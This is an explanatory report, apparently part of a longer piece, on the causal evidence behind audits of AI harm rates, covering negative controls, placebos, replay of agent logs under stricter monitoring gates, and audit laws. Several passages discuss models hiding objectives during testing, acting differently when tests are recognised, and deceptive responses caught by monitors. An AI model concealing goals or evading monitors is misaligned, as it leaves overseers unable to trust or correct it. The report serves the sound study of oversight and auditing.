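| The prompts represent the stated population and ask for harm | All | Refute only | Human review of prompts; comparison with real requests | Prompts, logs of use |
| The judge's error rates are known for each group of models | All | Yes, if human labels are correct | Human labels for random responses from each group | Outputs |
| The judge did not change between tests | Comparison, cause | Yes | Anchor sets, or regrading with one frozen judge | Stored outputs |
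| The models faced equally hard tests | Comparison, cause | Yes | Crossed prompts, with equal attempts and settings | Outputs, test logs |
| Models behave in use as they do in tests | Any claim about use | Refute only | Deployment simulation, then measurement after release | Logs of use |
| Consistency: the feature is one well-defined change | Cause | Refute only | Comparison of what each developer did | Training records |
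| Overlap: each kind of model occurs with and without the feature | Cause | Yes, for recorded characteristics | A count of models of each kind | Training records |
| No interference between models | Cause | Refute only | A search for models trained on other models' outputs | Training records |
| Exchangeability | Cause | Neither, from existing models alone | Negative controls and placebos for warning signs; random assignment to make it hold | Training records, ability to retrain |
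| Parallel trends, for comparisons within one run | Cause | Refute only | Comparison of trends before the change | Checkpoints |
| The effect is the same for the next model | Cause, when applied to a new recipe | Refute only, until someone trains that model | Separate estimates by family; retraining at several sizes | Training records, ability to retrain |

An outsider who can only query the models can check most of the assumptions needed to compare their harm rates. But nearly all the assumptions specific to causal claims can be checked only with access to at least the training records, which developers often don't publish.

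### Negative controls

A negative-control outcome is one that the training feature should not affect but that the suspected confounders would. Suppose the filters in the invented audit removed only text about weapons, and all 1,000 prompts asked for help with weapons. The auditor could also test the 20 models on requests for help with tax fraud. A weapons filter should have little effect on how models answer those requests, but a company that worries about misuse would probably train its models to refuse both kinds. If the harm rate on fraud requests is 5% for the filtered models and 11% for the unfiltered ones (also invented figures), the two groups must differ in some way other than the filter.

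The auditor could then subtract the 6-point gap on fraud from the 8-point gap on weapons. This leaves a 2-point reduction, the same as the earlier estimate that adjusted for refusal training. The subtraction is valid only if the other differences between companies lower both harm rates by the same number of points and the filter has no effect on fraud. If removing weapons text made models refuse more requests of every kind, the subtraction would remove part of the filter's own effect.

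A check must also be able to detect the problem it is meant to find. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025) gives an example from testing whether a model still depends on information its owner has removed. A lender stops using applicants' locations to predict default, but the model still uses commuting distance, which depends on location. A test that changes only the location shows no change in the predictions, so the model passes. The paper's method changes the location and everything that follows from it. On census data, it flagged every candidate model and returned zero for every control where zero was the correct result. An auditor can test a negative control in the same way, by trying it on one comparison with a known confounder and another without.

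### Placebo features

A placebo feature is one that can't have affected the outcome. A developer's later decisions are useful placebos, because filtering next year's data can't change this year's model. Suppose five of the 10 unfiltered models in the audit came from developers that began filtering afterwards, and that those five have an average harm rate of 12% while the other five average 16%. The 4-point gap suggests that companies inclined to filter had safer models even before they began filtering.

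In this example, refusal training explains the placebo gap. Both of the unfiltered models with extensive refusal training came from developers that filtered later, and the gap disappears after adjusting for refusal training. But an auditor without records of refusal training could easily miss the warning. With only five models in each group and the same spread of harm rates as before, the 95% interval for the placebo gap runs from −11 to +3 points. The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but it also includes a bias large enough to explain the whole 8-point gap between filtered and unfiltered models.

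An auditor can check whether the standard errors are right by comparing models on obviously irrelevant features, such as whether their names have an even or odd number of letters. Across many such arbitrary splits, about 5% of comparisons should be significant at the 5% level. If the auditor treated all 20,000 responses as independent, roughly 70% would be significant, because the standard error would be 0.4 points instead of the correct 2.2.

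### Balance tables and leaving out one family

A balance table compares the recorded characteristics of the two groups. For the audit, it might begin like this, again with invented figures.

| Characteristic | Filtered models | Unfiltered models | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive refusal training | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1.50 |
| Released in the past year | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.63 |
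| More than 30 billion parameters | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 |

The standardised difference is the gap between the groups divided by the typical standard deviation within them. Medical researchers often treat values above 0.1 as a sign of imbalance. With 10 models per group, the value is at least 0.2 if just one more model in one group has a characteristic, so the auditor should look at which characteristics differ most and how strongly they could affect harm. The table should leave out any mediator. Refusal training, for example, would be a mediator if filtering had led to it.

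In a leave-one-family-out fit, the auditor repeats the regression with each model family left out in turn. This shows whether the estimate depends on a single developer. In the earlier example with two families, the pooled estimate was −7.8 points, but the estimate was +4 without family A and −12 without family B. A large change may mean that the effect differs between families, so the auditor should investigate before treating the odd family as an error. A stable estimate does not rule out confounding, because a confounder present in every family would bias every refit.

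### Preregistration

An auditor preregisters a study by publishing or depositing the plan before seeing the results. The plan should fix the prompts, the definition of harm, the judge, the characteristics to adjust for, the rule for excluding models, and the results that would count as failing each check. Without a plan, an auditor with four benchmarks and five sets of adjustments can choose among 20 analyses. If filtering had no effect and the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is 64%. Real analyses of the same models overlap, which lowers that chance but still leaves it above 5%.

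Preregistration limits the auditor's freedom to choose a favourable result, but it does not remove any confounding caused by the developers' reasons for filtering.

### Why passing the checks does not prove exchangeability

Exchangeability is an assumption about harm rates that nobody has observed, such as the rates filtered models would have had without filtering. König and colleagues therefore write that researchers can't test the assumption with observational data alone, and can assess it only with experiments or prior knowledge of how the data arose.

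Even if the audit of weapons prompts had passed every check, it would not have shown how much of the 8-point gap filtering caused. Passing would mean that the two groups had equal harm rates on fraud, every recorded characteristic was balanced, the placebo gap was zero, and the 8-point gap remained after any one family was removed. Filtering could have caused all 8 points. But the developers that filtered could also have trained their models to refuse questions about weapons in particular, without disclosing it, and that training could have caused 6 of the 8 points. The checks would give the same results in both cases.

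Passing a check still counts against explanations that would have made it fail. For example, equal harm rates on fraud make general refusal training a less likely cause. A sensitivity analysis can show how strong the remaining explanations would have to be to account for the result.

### Records and what they make it possible to learn

A missing field in a log can matter more than a shortage of data. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) studies this problem for AI agents whose actions pass through a gate. A monitor scores the risk of each action, and the gate stops the run if a score is too high. A company with logs from a gate that allowed everything may want to know how much harm a stricter gate would have prevented. It can replay the logs by finding the point where the stricter gate would have stopped each run and counting only the harm before that point.

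In their simplest example, a run has four actions, and the stricter gate would have stopped the third. The gate would have prevented harm caused by the fourth action, but not harm caused by the second. A log that records only whether a run caused harm looks the same in both cases. If every run in the log is like this, the harm rate under the stricter gate could be anything from 0 to 1, even with unlimited runs. Recording the step at which harm occurred reduces that range to a single value.

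The range is narrower in ordinary logs, because many runs cause no harm or would never trigger the gate. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 runs caused harm, and the stricter gate would have stopped 60 of those 100. If the log does not show when the harm occurred, the harm rate under the stricter gate is between 4% and 10%. If the log shows that in 15 of the 60 the harm came before the gate would have stopped the run, the rate is 5.5%. In an experiment with 300 runs of a coding agent, Zhao and colleagues could certify with 95% confidence that the harm rate under a stricter gate was at most 6.4% with logs that recorded when harm occurred, and at most 15.9% with logs that did not.

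They also prove that, in general, a log is sufficient for replay only if any two runs with identical records would contribute the same result under the new gate. Replay also requires that nothing else changes and that the agent does not react to the gate in advance. They used a negative control to check the effect of announcing a gate. When the agent did not know about the gate, the results were consistent with replay. When its instructions mentioned the gate, 181 of 400 runs ended in a stop, more than replay had predicted.

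Logs are much less useful when the model itself changes. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the agent's model, the new one reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so replay could not estimate its harm rate. An audit of training needs new responses from each model and records of how developers made it.

Timing matters in those records too. In the 20-model audit, a dated record of decisions could show whether filtering led to the extra refusal training, and so whether its effect was −8 or −2 points. A developer that wants an auditor to be able to assess a training change should keep:

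- the date of each training decision and the reason for it
- a description of what each filter removed and what replaced it
- the amount and type of refusal training
- the base model, and any other models whose outputs went into the training data
- every test response, with its prompt, settings, attempt number and judge version
- the results for versions that the developer decided not to release

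### The case against relying on behavioural tests

Tests that examine only a model's outputs can't verify some safety claims. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) focus mainly on claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective throughout testing gives the same responses as a model that never had one, so the test results can't distinguish them. Adding prompts of the same kind doesn't help, because both models would answer those identically too.

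They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access that a rule implicitly assumes and the access that independent auditors can normally get. Their scale of access has five levels, starting with outputs alone and then documentation. They inventoried 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks and examined seven of them most closely. Auditors' usual access wasn't sufficient for every claim in any of the seven. These ratings depend on their reading of each text and their judgement of what access is normal, but the argument about hidden objectives doesn't depend on the ratings.

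Seth and Sankarapu want developers to also give auditors evidence from inside the model. They cite an experiment in which simple classifiers using a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If only one response in 100 were deceptive, about half the warnings would be false. Seth and Sankarapu also propose comparing a model's internal activity before and after training. This can reveal a change that doesn't show in the outputs, but if the developer altered several things at once, the auditor still can't tell which one caused it.

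Seth and Sankarapu accept that the argument has less force against narrower claims. They consider behavioural evidence sufficient to show that a model has a capability or to set bounds on its bias. A harm rate for a stated set of prompts and settings is a similarly narrow claim. The objection still applies when someone uses that rate to predict behaviour in ordinary use, because a model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them.

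### Proposals for disclosing assumptions

Access to a model's internals doesn't remove the need for identification assumptions. In *Position* (May 2026), Lin and Liu argue this about interpretability research, which tries to explain models through their internal workings. They describe an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal activity along a direction that seemed to represent a feature, and the model's behaviour changed as expected. Altering a different direction produced the same change, so the first result had not shown that the feature was responsible.

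Lin and Liu propose that a paper making a causal claim should:

1. state in its abstract whether the claim is causal
2. name the identification strategy
3. list the assumptions
4. test or stress at least one of them
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed

None of the 10 papers examined had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Two people then coded 30 more papers and again found no such section, but they worked from abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't tell what the full papers contained. The coders often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This disagreement is a good reason to give assumptions a fixed place in a report, so readers don't have to look for them among the limitations.

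The proposal suits harm audits well because an auditor can also mistake a regression's accurate predictions, or a judge's close agreement with people, for evidence of a cause.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (first released in August 2026) proposes that institutions prepare a "Validity Case" for each consequential claim an AI system makes about a person, such as a hiring system's label that an applicant is unreliable. The case would set out the claim, the evidence for it and the limits on its use. It would also specify what happens if the justification fails, such as narrowing the permitted use, looking for more evidence or withdrawing the claim. The paper warns against averaging different kinds of evidence into one score, because strong evidence on one point could hide a serious weakness on another. Similarly, in an audit of training, very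 precise harm rates should not make up for missing information about why developers filtered.

Requiring the auditor to say how the conclusion would change if each assumption were false lets readers see which assumptions matter. The list of assumptions is then less likely to become a formality that nobody acts on.

### Decisions that need only a range

An auditor can sometimes make a decision from a range of possible harm rates, without a single estimate. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* argues that if the evidence supports only a range, the question is whether the proposed action is justified throughout it. Under the minimum standards assumed earlier for the judge, the filtered models' true harm rate was between 1.1% and 7.5%. They pass a release limit of 10% wherever the true rate lies in that range, but if the limit is 5%, the auditor needs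 better information about the judge.

Zhao and colleagues show how to collect only the evidence that a decision requires. They considered two gates that refuse a risky action but let the agent try something else. The existing log had no examples of this because its gate had never refused anything. Their rule approved a gate if the harm rate was at most 25% and the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks, each with 95% confidence.

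| | Harm rate according to the log | Estimate after targeted reruns | Harm rate in a live test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% | Decline |
| Gate 2 | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to make either decision. The researchers restored the agent's saved state at the point where each gate would first have refused an action, and reran only what came after. Both decisions matched those from live tests, and the reruns needed 15% as many calls to the agent as testing both gates live. If the researchers had treated each refusal as the end of the run, they would have estimated 24.45% for gate 1 and wrongly approved it. The agents in these experiments were not trying to evade oversight, and most of the evidence comes from one coding sandbox.

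### What current rules ask of auditors

Illinois has gone furthest among US states. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers of the most powerful models to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as a check of the developer's internal controls and compliance with the Act. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed.

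The Act gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for this work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. Developers may require auditors to read the materials on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. This right could cover training records if the auditor needs them to check compliance, but the audit provisions don't mention retraining a model.

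They also do not require the auditor to estimate a harm rate or show that a training change reduced one. The Act comes closest to a causal question where it requires each large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it uses third parties to assess how well its measures work against catastrophic risk. If a developer promised a controlled comparison in its framework, the auditor would have to check whether the developer had carried it out. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it excludes much of what ordinary harm benchmarks measure.

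California and New York require less. Neither state requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that both only ask large developers to describe how they use third parties.

Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Each company committed to having an external auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the document doesn't specify a single testing method. On December 3, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026,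 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Whether a control works is partly a causal question, but it is much easier to answer than the effect of training, because an auditor could switch a monitor or gate on for randomly chosen test sessions and off for others without retraining anything. The accord's published terms let the companies and their auditors decide whether to do this. The White House has a separate framework for vetting models before release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the government had no plans to publish it, so outsiders can't check what evidence it requires.

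The European Union made some model evaluations mandatory, but Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) found no standards at the time for judging the quality of such evaluations. They proposed four requirements: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The EU's later code of practice is voluntary. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign it must have independent evaluators test their models, unless they can't find a qualified one or can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exemption relies on comparing two models, so the prompts, judges and settings need to match, but the developer doesn't have to explain why the models are similarly safe.

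Zhao and colleagues reviewed the EU, California and New York rules and found no general test of whether an agent's records are sufficient to assess a particular change. An Illinois audit or an assessment under the accord could therefore find that a developer kept its promises and that its controls work, yet provide no evidence that its training choices made its models safer. Requiring such evidence for every choice would be expensive, because confirming even a 2-point effect could take dozens of training runs. A more practical rule would require the evidence only when a developer claims that a particular change reduced harm.

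### A model statement for the invented audit

The following statement covers the original audit of 20 models. The details of its checks are invented, like the rest of the audit.

> The auditor tested 20 language models on the same 1,000 prompts, with one response per prompt, and one frozen judge graded every response. The measured harm rate was 6% for the 10 models with filtered pretraining data and 14% for the 10 unfiltered models. With models as the unit of analysis, the 95% interval for the 8-point gap is 3.3 to 12.7, but the gap does not by itself show an effect of filtering. Comparing models with similar refusal training gave an estimated effect of a 2-point fall, with an interval from a fall of 5.3 to a rise of 1.3, so the data do not show whether filtering reduces harm. This estimate assumes that developers chose their refusal training independently of filtering, which records confirm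 for 14 of the 20 models. If filtering led to the extra refusal training, its full effect could be 8 points. The estimate also assumes that no unrecorded cause matters, but filtered models were more often recent, and the auditor did not adjust for release date. A cause that lowers harm by 10 points and is 20 percentage points more common among filtered models would account for the whole estimate. The auditor treated the 10 filters as one kind of change after reading descriptions of them, without seeing the text they removed. The auditor also assumed that no model's training data included another audited model's outputs, but four developers did not answer this question. The last assumption is that the judge makes the same errors for both groups. Human labels for 50 random responses per model gave a false positive rate of about 2% in each group, but could not rule out a difference of 2 points,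 which would be as large as the estimated effect. As a placebo check, the auditor compared unfiltered models from developers that later began filtering with the other unfiltered models. The first group's harm rate was 4 points lower, and the gap disappeared after adjustment for refusal training, but with five models in each group, this check could have missed a large bias. The results support the claim that the filtered models in this sample gave fewer responses that the judge labelled harmful. They do not support a claim that filtering would make another model safer, or any claim about harm rates in ordinary use. A developer that wants to make the causal claim should train several models with the filter and several without it, keeping the rest of the recipe fixed.
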